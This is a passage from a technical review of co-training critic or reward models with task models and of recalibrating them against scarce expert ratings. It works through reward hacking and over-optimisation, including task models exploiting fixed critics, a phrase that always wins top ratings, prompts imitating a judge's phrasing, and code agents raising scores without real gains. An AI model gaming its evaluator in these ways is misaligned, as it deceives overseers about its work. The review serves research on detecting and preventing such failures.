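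Another risk of rewarding a critic only for results is that its text could drift away from ordinary language, as long as the task model still responded to it. Akyürek and colleagues found little sign of this and suspect that GPT-3 responds best to natural language, but nothing in the training prevents such drift. It would be a serious loss for an expert who audits explanations, as in CommentNEPA.

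### Shared or separate weights

Neither team trained both the shared and separate versions, so the choice between them rests mostly on argument. The clearest objection to sharing weights is interference, because every update for the critique task also changes the writer, and frequent corrections to the critic would repeatedly disturb it. Akyürek and colleagues raise this objection but don't measure the damage. Sharing could also help, since examples of what is wrong with a summary may teach the model to write better ones.

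Neither design clearly has fewer blind spots. A separate critic may catch mistakes that a shared model would miss both when doing the task and when critiquing it, but a much smaller critic will also miss errors that the task model could have recognised. If developers start both models from the same weights, as many do, the critic has little independence from the task model until training makes the two differ.

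Training a small critic alongside the task model adds little computation. A separate critic as large as the task model doubles the number of weights that developers must store and update, though training time may rise by much less.

The strongest reason for separate weights is that developers can freeze one model while training the other. If the critic becomes lenient, they can restore an earlier version of it without changing the task model. With shared weights, restoring the critic also undoes any improvement in the writing since that version. Developers could keep an old copy of the shared model to use as a critic, but they would have two sets of weights anyway. Freezing one model is also the only way to find out which of the two caused a gain. Separate weights seem the better default for a system whose critic needs repeated correction from experts.

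### Cooper and the answer checker

Most newer methods train both models by reinforcement in one running process. The usual technique is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The task model writes several answers to the same question, the critic gives each one a reward, and the program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

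Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the critic rewards all four answers equally, every advantage is zero and the task model learns nothing from the question. A critic that gives many answers the same rating is as unhelpful here as in choosing prompts.

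*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to mathematics. Its critic is a reward model that takes the problem, the task model's answer and a reference answer as input. After each batch, Cooper updates the task model with GRPO, then updates the critic on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, using the pairwise loss from reward modelling. The loss is 0.13 if the critic scores the correct answer 2 and the incorrect one 0, and 2.13 if the scores are swapped.

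Cooper builds the pairs with a rule-based checker that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. On one test set, 96 per cent of the answers the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 per cent of all correct answers, because it often failed to parse unusual formats. The answers it accepts are therefore safe to use as correct examples, but 28 per cent of those it rejected on the same test were also correct, so its rejections are not safe to use as incorrect examples. To get incorrect examples, Cooper has another copy of the starting model rewrite a correct solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and keeps the result if the checker rejects it.

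Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 problems. They compared Cooper with two baselines, one that used the checker directly as the reward and one that used the same critic without updating it. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
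| Fixed critic | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Critic updated during training | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(These are averages of the five published scores. The paper prints higher averages for Qwen before training and with the fixed critic, which do not match those scores.)

The fixed critic severely degraded both models. With Qwen, rewards jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 while accuracy on the tracked benchmark collapsed. Under the updated critic, rewards stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

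The fixed critic had scored 89.4 per cent beforehand on a benchmark for judging mathematical answers, higher than verifiers up to six times its size. The updated critic's score stayed around 89.7 throughout training, so the updates prevented the collapse without noticeably improving the critic on a fixed test. *EvoRS* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a review of other work, that a critic's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs does not ensure that it can still distinguish between the answers the current task model gives to one question.

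The comparison has two limits. First, the updated critic received new information from the checker at every step, while the fixed critic received none, so the experiment supports correcting a critic with outside information more than it supports updating a critic in general. Second, the checker alone did almost as well as Cooper, so the trained critic added only about half a point where a reliable checker was available.

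### ECHO and the critic's reward for useful advice

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ECHO, a method for training a critic that writes advice for agents in simulated environments, such as an online shop or a household. The agent attempts a task and receives a score, s₀, from the environment's official scoring. The critic sees the attempt and its score, then writes eight separate critiques. The agent retries the task once with each critique, which yields eight new scores. ECHO then updates both the agent and the critic by GRPO.

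The agent's reward is its new score s₁. The critic's reward is

ln((1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1))

The logarithm gives more credit for improvements near a perfect score of 1, where flaws are harder to find. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 gets a credit of 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 gets 0.29.

GRPO removes some of this effect. All eight critiques concern the same first attempt, so they share s₀, which cancels when the program subtracts the group's average. The logarithm still changes the comparison within a group. If three critiques lead to scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the step from 0.9 to 1.0 is a quarter as large as the step from 0.5 to 0.9 on the plain scale, but almost two thirds as large on the logarithmic one. With plain scores as the reward, each critique would receive the same advantage as the attempt that followed it. When Li and colleagues tested the plain reward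 on the two environments that award partial scores, results fell by 2 to 4 points.

They also reran training with a critic whose weights never changed. "No critic" in the table means ordinary GRPO.

| | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
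| Qwen3-4B, ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no critic | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 | 79.0 |

ECHO did best in every column of the results table, and it took only 11 to 25 per cent more training time than ordinary GRPO. On average, a frozen critic was slightly worse than none. That average depends on one environment, the science simulator SciWorld, where the frozen critic lowered the agents' scores by about 10 points. The frozen critic beat training without a critic in five of the eight comparisons.

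Li and colleagues conclude that a critic goes stale as the agent's mistakes change. They have some direct evidence that the mistakes do change, because when they had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose failures from early, middle and late training, the common causes shifted. The critiques changed too. In the online shop, the share that pinpointed an error rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and the share that gave only general guidance fell from 62 to 9 per cent.

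But the frozen critic seems to have been the starting model, with no training as a critic. Its poor results could mean that an untrained critic gives poor advice, not that a good critic becomes outdated. A better test would be to train the critic until halfway through the run, then freeze it. Another would be to pair the late agent with the early critic, and the early agent with the late critic. If staleness is the problem, each agent should do best with the critic from its own period.

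There is good evidence that the critiques themselves help. Late in training, a second attempt at the shopping task raised the score by an average of 7.5 points with a critique and 0.2 points without one. Some of this gain comes from the agent learning to follow advice. Its second attempts addressed the problem named in the critique 75 per cent of the time early in training and 95 per cent later.

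The prompt for ECHO's critic, however, contains the official score and an instruction to treat it as absolutely correct, so the critic only has to explain the score and suggest an improvement. CommentNEPA's critic has to produce the rating itself.

*Critique-RL* treats judging answers and giving advice as two abilities that need separate training. When its critic was rewarded only for better revisions, its advice improved but it remained poor at telling good answers from bad. The method therefore first trains the critic's verdicts against known answers, then rewards useful advice while keeping the verdicts accurate. Cooper covers only the verdict, and ECHO only the advice. A critic needs both abilities if it controls which summaries pass and guides the task model's revisions.

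### Training the task model while a rubric changes

A critic can also change while its weights stay fixed. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), which trains a small task model by reinforcement learning while another model rewrites the critic's prompt.

For essay writing, the task model had 1.5 billion parameters. The critic was an off-the-shelf model with 32 or 72 billion parameters, which scored each essay by a rubric in its prompt. After every ten batches, a third model, also of 32 or 72 billion, examined a sample of recent essays with their scores. For each essay, it looked for scoring errors and loopholes that the task model might be exploiting, then proposed a revised rubric with new criteria, examples or score ranges. It then merged the proposals into one rubric. The third model revised the rubric 40 times in one pass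 through about 26,000 essay assignments.

Kim and colleagues explain why a rubric should become more detailed. A rubric sorts essays into classes and gives all the essays in a class the same reward. At best, this reward is the average true quality of the class:

reward for class o at time t = average of r(s) over all essays s in that class

Suppose the rubric's only criterion is whether an essay has a clear structure, and two well-structured essays have true qualities of 6 and 8. Both receive a reward of 7, the average, so training does not favour the better one. Adding a criterion for how an essay handles counterarguments may distinguish the two, so that their rewards become 6 and 8.

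The formula assumes that every new class receives its true average, which the method cannot guarantee. A criterion that rewarded longer essays would also split the class, but could give the higher reward to the wrong half. The third model is supposed to detect such errors, but it has no human score to compare with.

Kim and colleagues compared MPO with three fixed prompts: the initial one, an expert-written one, and one that GPT-4o had refined before training. GPT-4o then judged 10,000 pairs of essays by the finished models, and the MPO models ranked above all three baselines. The size of the critic mattered more than the size of the model revising the rubric, and using the 72-billion-parameter model for both gave the best results.

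Beating the expert's prompt is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o judged the essays and an expert might not have preferred the same ones. The rewards during training don't resolve this either. The maximum score rose as the rubric gained criteria and wider score ranges, so essays of the same quality could earn more points. One problem from prompt selection is less severe in MPO. The task model keeps learning from newly written essays, so no long record of ratings under old rubrics holds back the effect of a new one.

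*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* replaces the third model with a trained rubric writer, which produces criteria for each question that a frozen judge then applies. The rubric writer receives a reward of 1 if its criteria lead the judge to rank a pair of answers correctly, and 0 otherwise. The judge can be as small as 0.6 billion parameters because it only has to apply the criteria it is given. This fits the earlier finding that models often apply an expert's standard well once someone has written it down. But the method builds the pairs from the task model's own outputs, without human labels, so a "correct" ranking is one that agrees with the method's own assumption about which output is better.

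### What corrects each critic

All these methods update a critic, but they differ in where the correction comes from. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) trains a critic to rate the passages that a model extracts from a long document before answering. It updates the critic only on ratings that are consistent with the outcome. The outcome is an indirect check on the ratings, since a model can reach the right answer from poor evidence.

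*Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* trains a model without an external judge or correct answers. Several copies of the model propose solutions, critique one another and revise. A critique earns a reward if it helps another copy improve its solution, and training updates the weights that all the copies share. The method improved on earlier ones in which a model rewards itself. But the model's own evaluation has to determine what counts as an improvement, so a critique based on an error that every copy shares can earn a reward.

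| Method | What changes in the critic | What corrects the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Weights shared with the writer | Human critiques and judgements |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Weights of a small separate model | Written critiques, then reference answers |
| Hong and colleagues | Weights of a separate reward model | A rule-based answer checker |
| Li and colleagues | Weights of a separate model | The environment's official score |
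| *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* | Weights of a reward model | Consistency with the outcome |
| Kim and colleagues | The rubric in its prompt | A model much larger than the task model |
| *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* | Weights of the rubric writer | Pairs built from the task model's outputs |
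| *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* | Weights shared with the solver | Nothing outside the model |

Only Saunders and colleagues used people to judge the outputs of successive models, and they did so between rounds of training. None of the methods that train continuously on both the task and the critique involves an expert. Their closest equivalents are the answer checker and the environment's score, which also underlie the clearest results.

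### Why correct answers are a poor stand-in for an expert

An answer checker can label every new output with almost no effort. Cooper went through its 10,000 problems ten times and could build a new pair for the critic from each problem every time, up to 100,000 pairs in all, so the checker's corrections kept up with changes in the task model. If an expert needed five minutes for each pair, labelling that many would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Cooper's success is little evidence of what would happen if only five outputs in every hundred were labelled, as in the CommentNEPA example, and the labels arrived after the task model had already changed.

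When a task has correct answers, a program can also generate mistakes easily. It could similarly alter a good summary of the Hawaiian letter by replacing the official's request for a definition of "sufficiently avoid" with a request for an exemption. The altered summary is certainly worse, and a critic could learn to catch misstatements from thousands of such pairs. But the pairs wouldn't teach it to flag the sentence about the correspondent's biography, which is accurate. That sentence is a flaw only because of what the agency needs from a summary, so no program could have built a pair around it before an expert pointed it out.

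Once an expert has said to look for biographical sentences, a model can check for them quite reliably, so part of the expert's judgement can be turned into a check. The rest is harder to write down. For example, an official's position might be worth mentioning if it explains how the agency will have to apply the rule, but somebody has to decide when it does.

Experts also disagree, while a mathematical answer is the same for everybody. The people who compared answers and critiques for Saunders and colleagues agreed with one another about 75 per cent of the time on both. Saunders and colleagues doubt that critiques make sense as a training signal where people want different things, unless somebody decides how to resolve the differences. However, they think a strong critic could help by listing many possible flaws, so that each person could pick out the ones that matter to them. A critic trained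 towards a single correct verdict would not learn to do this.

The hardest problem is knowing whether the training has worked. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers train a reward model mostly because they can't measure the true reward directly. They then judge the reward model by whether people approve of the outputs it leads to. The same kind of approval was used to train it, so a mistake in the training is likely to reappear in the evaluation. Hong and colleagues could see their fixed critic fail because they had mathematics benchmarks that did not depend on it. If the task had been to summarise public comments, and the critic's ratings had been the only measure, a reward close to 1 would have looked like a success.

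## How the critic and the expert come apart

Suppose a critic in CommentNEPA matches the expert's ratings on average in January, but by July its ratings average two points higher than the expert's. This is drift, a loss of agreement between critic and expert over time, whatever the cause. The task model may have started writing kinds of summaries on which nobody has corrected the critic. The program may be selecting drafts that the critic happens to overrate. The critic and the task model may now share a preference that the expert lacks. The expert's own criteria may have changed, or a provider may have replaced the model behind the API.

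Any of these causes could produce the same two-point gap on the latest summaries. A developer can tell them apart by having the critic and the expert re-rate some old summaries, and by having the expert rate a few random drafts as well as those the program passed on.

| Cause | Old summaries, rated again | New summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of output | Critic and expert still agree | They disagree even on drafts picked at random |
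| Selection of overrated drafts | Critic and expert still agree | They agree on random drafts, but the critic is too high on selected ones |
| Shared preference | The critic is too high only where the favoured feature appears | The same, and the feature becomes more common |
| Changed criteria | The expert's ratings have moved | They disagree wherever the new criteria matter |
| Replaced critic model | The critic's ratings have moved | The disagreement begins on one date |

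A shift counts only if it is larger than the usual variation between repeated ratings of the same summary. Several causes can also act at once. For example, if the same model writes and rates the summaries, replacing it changes both.

### Summaries on which nobody has corrected the critic

Optimisation is meant to change the outputs, so the expert's corrections gradually go out of date. For example, the expert may have corrected the critic on summaries that included biographies, while the newer summaries have none. New letters can have the same effect even if the prompt stays the same, for instance when the agency moves from a solar plan to a nuclear plant.

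*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) tested how much this mismatch matters. Its critic relies on a trained model that writes grading criteria for each set of answers. After the task model had improved, the researchers trained this rubric writer further, using answers from either the original task model or the improved one. Training on the improved model's answers gave larger gains, and training on the original model's answers could make the rubric writer worse, so extra training alone does not explain the difference. On all four benchmarks, the improved task model also did better when trained further with the newer rubric writer than with the older one. ECHO did not test a trained but outdated critic, and this experiment comes close to doing so.

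### Picking the best-rated draft

A critic will overrate the drafts it selects even if its agreement with the expert never changes. Suppose the true quality of drafts of a summary is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The critic's rating is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. A high rating can come from a good draft or from an error in the draft's favour, so choosing the highest-rated draft selects for both quality and error.

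Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With quality and rating both measured from the average draft, it is

expected true quality = rating × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here the two variances are equal, so the selected draft is worth half its rating.

| Drafts to choose from | Average rating of the selected draft | Its true quality | Overstatement | True quality of the best draft |
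|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |

If the average draft deserves a 6, the critic gives the best-rated of 16 drafts about 8.5, when it deserves about 7.25. An expert who saw only the selected drafts would conclude that the critic is more than a point too lenient, although its average error over all the drafts is zero. Correcting the critic for this would make it too harsh on ordinary drafts.

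Each extra round of CommentNEPA's self-critique loop adds a draft to choose from, which raises both the real quality of the chosen draft and the amount by which the critic overrates it. More rounds can therefore be worthwhile even though the final rating exaggerates their benefit. A more accurate critic raises real quality and reduces the overrating. If the standard deviation of the critic's error falls to 0.5, the best-rated of 16 drafts has a rating of 1.97 and a real quality of 1.58.

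Unlike in this example, each revision in the loop follows the critic's advice, which can improve the drafts but can also steer them towards the critic's errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that if the errors are well behaved, the average overstatement grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of drafts. They extend this bound to searches that react to earlier ratings, but only if the errors remain equally well behaved given everything the search has already tried. A task model that has read the critic's comments may well break that condition.

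### When more selection makes the work worse

In the example, true quality never stops rising, because the errors are independent of quality and of one another. Other patterns of error give different results, and some are harmless. If half the variance in the critic's error is common to all draft summaries of a letter, perhaps because the critic overrates summaries of short letters, that half can't affect which draft it chooses. The best-rated of 16 drafts then has a true quality of 1.44 on average, instead of 1.25.

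Errors that favour bad drafts are more serious. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with quality. The ratings are as spread out as before, so the best-rated of 16 drafts still averages a rating of 2.50, but its true quality averages −0.62, worse than a draft picked at random. A few dozen expert ratings would probably reveal the problem, since the critic's ratings have a correlation of −0.35 with true quality.

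A rare flaw is harder to catch. Suppose that one draft in 100 contains a phrase that always earns the critic's top rating, and that these drafts have an average true quality of −1. The other drafts are as in the first example. Choosing from 4 drafts gives an average true quality of 0.66, and choosing from 16 gives 0.91. Choosing from 100 gives almost zero, because 63 per cent of sets that size include a draft with the phrase, and such a draft is always chosen. An expert who checked 30 random drafts would have a 74 per cent chance of never seeing the phrase.

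This rise and fall is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in 2022, with models that are now far out of date. A reward model with 6 billion weights played the part of the human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from these labels and then served as critics. As optimisation against a small critic continued, the large model's score rose at first and later fell. For picking the best of n answers, the large model's score followed

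score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers differ from the task model's usual ones. It is 0.80 for the best of 4, 1.35 for the best of 16 and 3.16 for the best of 60,000. α is the gain per unit of d at the start, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. The score peaks when d is α/2β, and at α/β it is back where it started. The researchers chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000.

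They point out that independent errors like those in the first example cannot explain the fall, so the critics must have had errors that optimisation could exploit. More labels reduced the damage, but critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A task model five times as large did not over-optimise more. This is some evidence against the DUET developers' worry that a stronger task model outgrows its critic, but the test covered only two task-model sizes.

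Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and asked how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. The gain was roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. The formula fitted closely in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Because of the logarithm, going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 raises the limit set by the labels by only about 41 per cent. Optimising beyond that limit brings no further gain and risks a decline.

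Their theory assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about people's preferences. But a CommentNEPA critic can judge summaries fairly well before any expert corrects it, so the limit probably applies only to the part of the expert's standard that the model doesn't already know. Both sets of experiments also used a large reward model in place of people.

The problem persists with newer systems. *SpecBench* (2026) includes a study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues of agents that repeatedly rewrite code to improve an easily computed test score, which came from a program rather than a critic. In 74 per cent of runs on one benchmark and 47 per cent on another, the score improved without any gain on the real task. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes the same failure in working systems that optimise prompts against a model judge, including prompts that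 imitated the judge's phrasing. On 47 contract-analysis cases, exploiting the evaluation gave a pass rate of 100 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for a clean baseline. These figures did not come from a controlled comparison, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes.

### Essays that improved only for their own critic

The clearest comparison with human ratings is in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model wrote and judged each revision, with a different prompt for each role. Writer and judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings. Three human annotators with a background in the humanities also rated every essay by the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of one essay.

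With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. People agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they saw no improvement, or even a decline, in depth, detail and style after the first round.

One essay about a school choral team shows how this happened. Over two revisions, the howling wind became "relentless" and the heavy rain "torrential", and the essay gained a closing moral about leadership but no new event. The judge's detail score rose from 5 to 8 to 9, and its depth score rose from 6 to 7 to 9. The next version was almost unchanged, but its detail score fell to 7.

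When GPT-3.5 rated each essay in a fresh call, without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also statistically insignificant when the writer and judge received different numbers of earlier rounds. With 23 essays per setting, the test could have missed a moderate gap, but the result suggests that giving the writer and judge the same history did more harm than using the same model for both. CommentNEPA's critic receives the letter and the summary, and it would be better not to add earlier drafts and ratings to its input.

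GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but human raters scored its later essays higher too. Current models may do better still, although nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on them with human raters.

### Preferences that critic and task model share

Pan, He and colleagues suspect that the writer and judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model, but they did not test this by using different models for the two roles. Other evidence, such as Alexander's experiment, shows self-preference, in which a model favours its own outputs. The earlier research that Pan, He and colleagues review is mixed. One study found only limited evidence that models favour their own answers, while another found that models favoured machine-written answers over human ones more than people did. Using a different company's model as the critic would not remove this bias towards machine-written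 answers.

Self-preference does less harm in CommentNEPA than one might expect, because the same model writes all the drafts of a letter, and adding an equal bonus to their ratings leaves their order unchanged. The bonus may still lift a mediocre draft to the required rating and so end the self-critique loop too early. The order can also change if some drafts get a larger bonus than others. *Pride and Prejudice* finds that the bias grows over rounds of self-refinement, which suggests that later drafts get a larger bonus.

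Averaging several critics' ratings is an obvious defence, and Afrin and Shihab show where it fails. For J critics whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the averaged error has a variance of

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If ρ is 0.5, five critics reduce the variance to 60 per cent of a single critic's, and ten reduce it to 55 per cent. With this ρ, adding more critics can't reduce it below 50 per cent.

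They also prove that nobody can identify the shared part of the error from the critics' ratings alone. Suppose every critic adds a point to summaries that contain a biography. The ratings would be the same if a biography really made a summary one point better. The critics agree about the biography in both cases, so comparing their ratings wouldn't reveal the error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the same risk, though not as a measured result, when models evaluate one another's evaluations. Their verdicts can become more consistent with each other while moving away from human judgement.

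Expert ratings can reveal an error that all the critics share, but they contain errors too. If the expert misreads a good summary and gives it a 3, every critic will appear to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a reference rating is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the critics. A developer can remove this effect statistically by having two experts rate separately, as long as the experts' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the critics'.

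Ratings from another model are a weaker check than ratings from people. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that one of Wahi's benchmarks for calibrating a judge of code quality had 15 examples labelled by people and 39 labelled by a model that people had helped to calibrate. High agreement with those labels is therefore partly agreement between models.

### Experts who change their criteria

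Shankar and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" in 2024, in work on EvalGen, a tool that helps people build model judges. They found, as *RubricCraft* (2026) summarises it, that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading changes the criteria, and that some criteria exist only in relation to the outputs people have seen. For example, the expert in CommentNEPA may not think about authorship until several summaries in a row have opened with a career history.

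When an expert's standard changes, earlier ratings still reflect the old one, and a critic fitted to old and new ratings together will match neither. *Who's Keeping Score?* criticises tools that require people to state their criteria at the start. Its own tool derives criteria from examples by finding what items with the same score have in common and how they differ from items with other scores.

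Raters' standards can also change between rounds of review. If raters become stricter, they can hide a real improvement, and if they become more generous, they can create a false one. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected human ratings of research ideas in two waves and used control ideas to measure how far the raters' standards had moved. It tuned a system for generating ideas to the first wave's ratings, then tested whether the system's ideas improved in the second wave after correcting for that movement. CommentNEPA could include a few old summaries in each batch of reviews to measure changes in its reviewers' standards.

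In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that standards also rise as models improve. Their system judges how human a chatbot's conversation seems, and they expect people to demand more than basic coherence once every chatbot achieves it. They do not measure this change. They also found that a fixed panel of experts was unanimous on only about half of the responses. A short reply could seem cold to one expert and suitably restrained to another. Replacing one expert with another can therefore look like criteria drift unless the records include who gave each rating.

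Writing the new criterion into the critic prompt may not be enough to change the critic's ratings. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested 1,000 health conversations with answers by reversing the meaning of the grading criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed in only 17 per cent of cases with Gemma and 32 per cent with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but the failure rate is high. Wahi likewise reports that in one attempt at calibration, several refinements of a rubric failed to improve agreement, while having the judge give its reasons before the score did. PRBench's judges applied detailed expert criteria well, so the problem is not universal. After changing a critic prompt, a developer should check that the ratings of the affected summaries have changed.

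### A new model behind the same prompt

When a provider replaces the critic's model, the ratings can change even if the prompt stays the same. Zhang and Yang found that new versions of judges chose substantially different top proposals.

*Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it rates. It introduces two changes to the judge. One gives the judge's prompt to a smaller model. The other keeps the model but makes the prompt stricter, with an instruction to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. If the judge rated old answers again, the new ratings would reveal either change, but they alone would not show whether the model or the prompt was responsible. Recording the model version and prompt used for every rating would make that clear.

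If the provider replaces only the task model, the critic's ratings of old summaries stay the same. But the new summaries may differ enough that the critic and the expert disagree about them. This would look like the effect of a changed task prompt, except that it would start suddenly.

### A fixed critic or a moving one

Cooper's fixed critic failed badly in mathematics, and Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in video generation in *CORE*. Over 1,000 training steps, the fixed critic's average score rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while the share of videos with noticeable motion fell from 68 to 28 per cent. The generated videos had moved outside the range of the critic's training data, but it still gave them high scores.

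*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that updating the critic alongside the task model reduces this problem, but this overstates the success of methods that update the critic without new human judgements. Even with new judgements, the improvement is limited. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, a small critic learned from fresh labels on the task model's latest answers, and the task model then trained against that critic. A larger reward model supplied the labels in place of people.

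After one round, heavy optimisation pushed the larger model's score below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed above zero under equally heavy optimisation, but the gains had begun to level off after the third round and some over-optimisation remained. The best results came from training each critic on all the labels collected so far and restarting the task model from its original weights. When training continued from the latest task model, the model over-optimised again in the second round, and its average score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Improving the critic did not fix a task model that had already learned to exploit a worse one. Prompt selection has an advantage here because CommentNEPA can return to an old task prompt at any time.

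Results from Su and colleagues also suggest that retraining the critic is not enough on its own. In some runs they kept retraining it but left out CORE's safeguards on the generator. The share of videos with motion rose at first to between 84 and 90 per cent, then fell to between 17 and 19 per cent. The critic was still learning from preferences between real videos, but nobody had rated the generated ones, and training treated each of them as worse than a good real video. The generator also had a target score of 0.9, but the critic's scores stayed near 0.55 in the run they analysed, so training kept pushing the generator to change. CORE stops rewarding a higher score once a generated video scores as high as a matching real one, and it keeps the generated videos similar to real ones in other ways. With these safeguards, 87 per cent of videos still had motion after 600 steps.

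This is evidence that updating a critic is not enough to prevent collapse. It is weaker evidence that an updated critic follows its task model away from the expert, because the collapse seems to have come mainly from the generator's target, and quality was measured by an automated benchmark. In one version of DUET, the critic agreed less with the reference evaluator at the end than at the start, but that evaluator was also a model. Support for this second risk therefore comes largely from Afrin and Shihab's proof. A critic that learns only from the task model's outputs and other models' opinions cannot detect an error they all share.

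A fixed critic at least keeps the same errors. Expert ratings from January still show how well it judges summaries like January's, and its scores from different months can be compared. If no new expert ratings are coming, it seems safer to keep the critic fixed and limit the optimisation, by using few drafts per letter and stopping early, than to let the critic learn from the task model's outputs. If expert ratings arrive regularly, updating the critic is better, because a fixed critic cannot use them.

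Developers who update the critic could keep a frozen copy of an earlier version and have both rate some of the model's new outputs. If the current critic's ratings rise while the frozen copy's fall, one of them probably no longer matches the expert's standard. The expert would have to decide which, since the newer critic may have learned to recognise a quality that the older one missed.

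## Recalibrating the critic with few expert ratings

Recalibration means revising the critic with new expert ratings to restore its agreement with the expert. Suppose CommentNEPA produces 1,000 first-draft summaries a week and the expert has time to rate 50. The developers have to decide which 50 the expert sees, when to revise the critic, which past ratings to use, how to write the new critic prompt, and what test it must pass before it replaces the old one.

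### Errors among the highly rated summaries

An agency that sends the expert only the summaries the critic rated poorly, since those most need fixing, might correct the critic in the wrong direction. Suppose 800 of 1,000 summaries are good and 200 are poor. The critic passes 760 good summaries and 100 poor ones, and fails the other 140. An expert who reviews only those 140 would agree with 100 of the failures and find 40 too harsh. The agency would then make the critic more lenient, even though the critic had already passed 100 poor summaries that the expert never saw. In a random sample of 50 from all 1,000, the expert would find about five poor summaries that passed and two good ones that failed, and the agency would make the critic stricter.

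*The RAT* (2026) compared model judges with human annotators on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several documents. The judges recognised most successes but also accepted many failures, so they overstated the success rate.

A random sample is also the simplest way to measure agreement. Suppose the critic is off by one point on 900 ordinary summaries and by three points on 100 hard ones, so its average error is 1.2 points. If an expert rated only hard summaries, the measured gap would be 3 points. If half of the next week's sample were ordinary summaries, the measured gap would fall to 2 without any change in the critic. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises a related practice, in which developers collect expert ratings on whatever outputs are convenient, report high agreement, and then stop using the ratings.

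Random samples are noisy. To reduce this noise, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) has other models rate all the outputs, which takes no human time, and calculates how well the judge agrees with those models overall. It then draws 20 random subsets and gives people the one in which this agreement is closest to the overall figure to rate. Across 15 datasets, the error in estimating the judge's agreement with people was 18.7 per cent lower than with a single random subset. The method had a smaller advantage in deciding whether a judge was good enough to use, beating random selection about 65 per cent of the time.

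Their method also did better than sampling an equal number of outputs at each of the judge's ratings. But the chosen subset isn't a simple random sample, so the usual margins of error don't apply. For a small team that wants to know whether the critic changed this week, simple random sampling is easier to interpret.

### Choosing summaries the critic is unsure about

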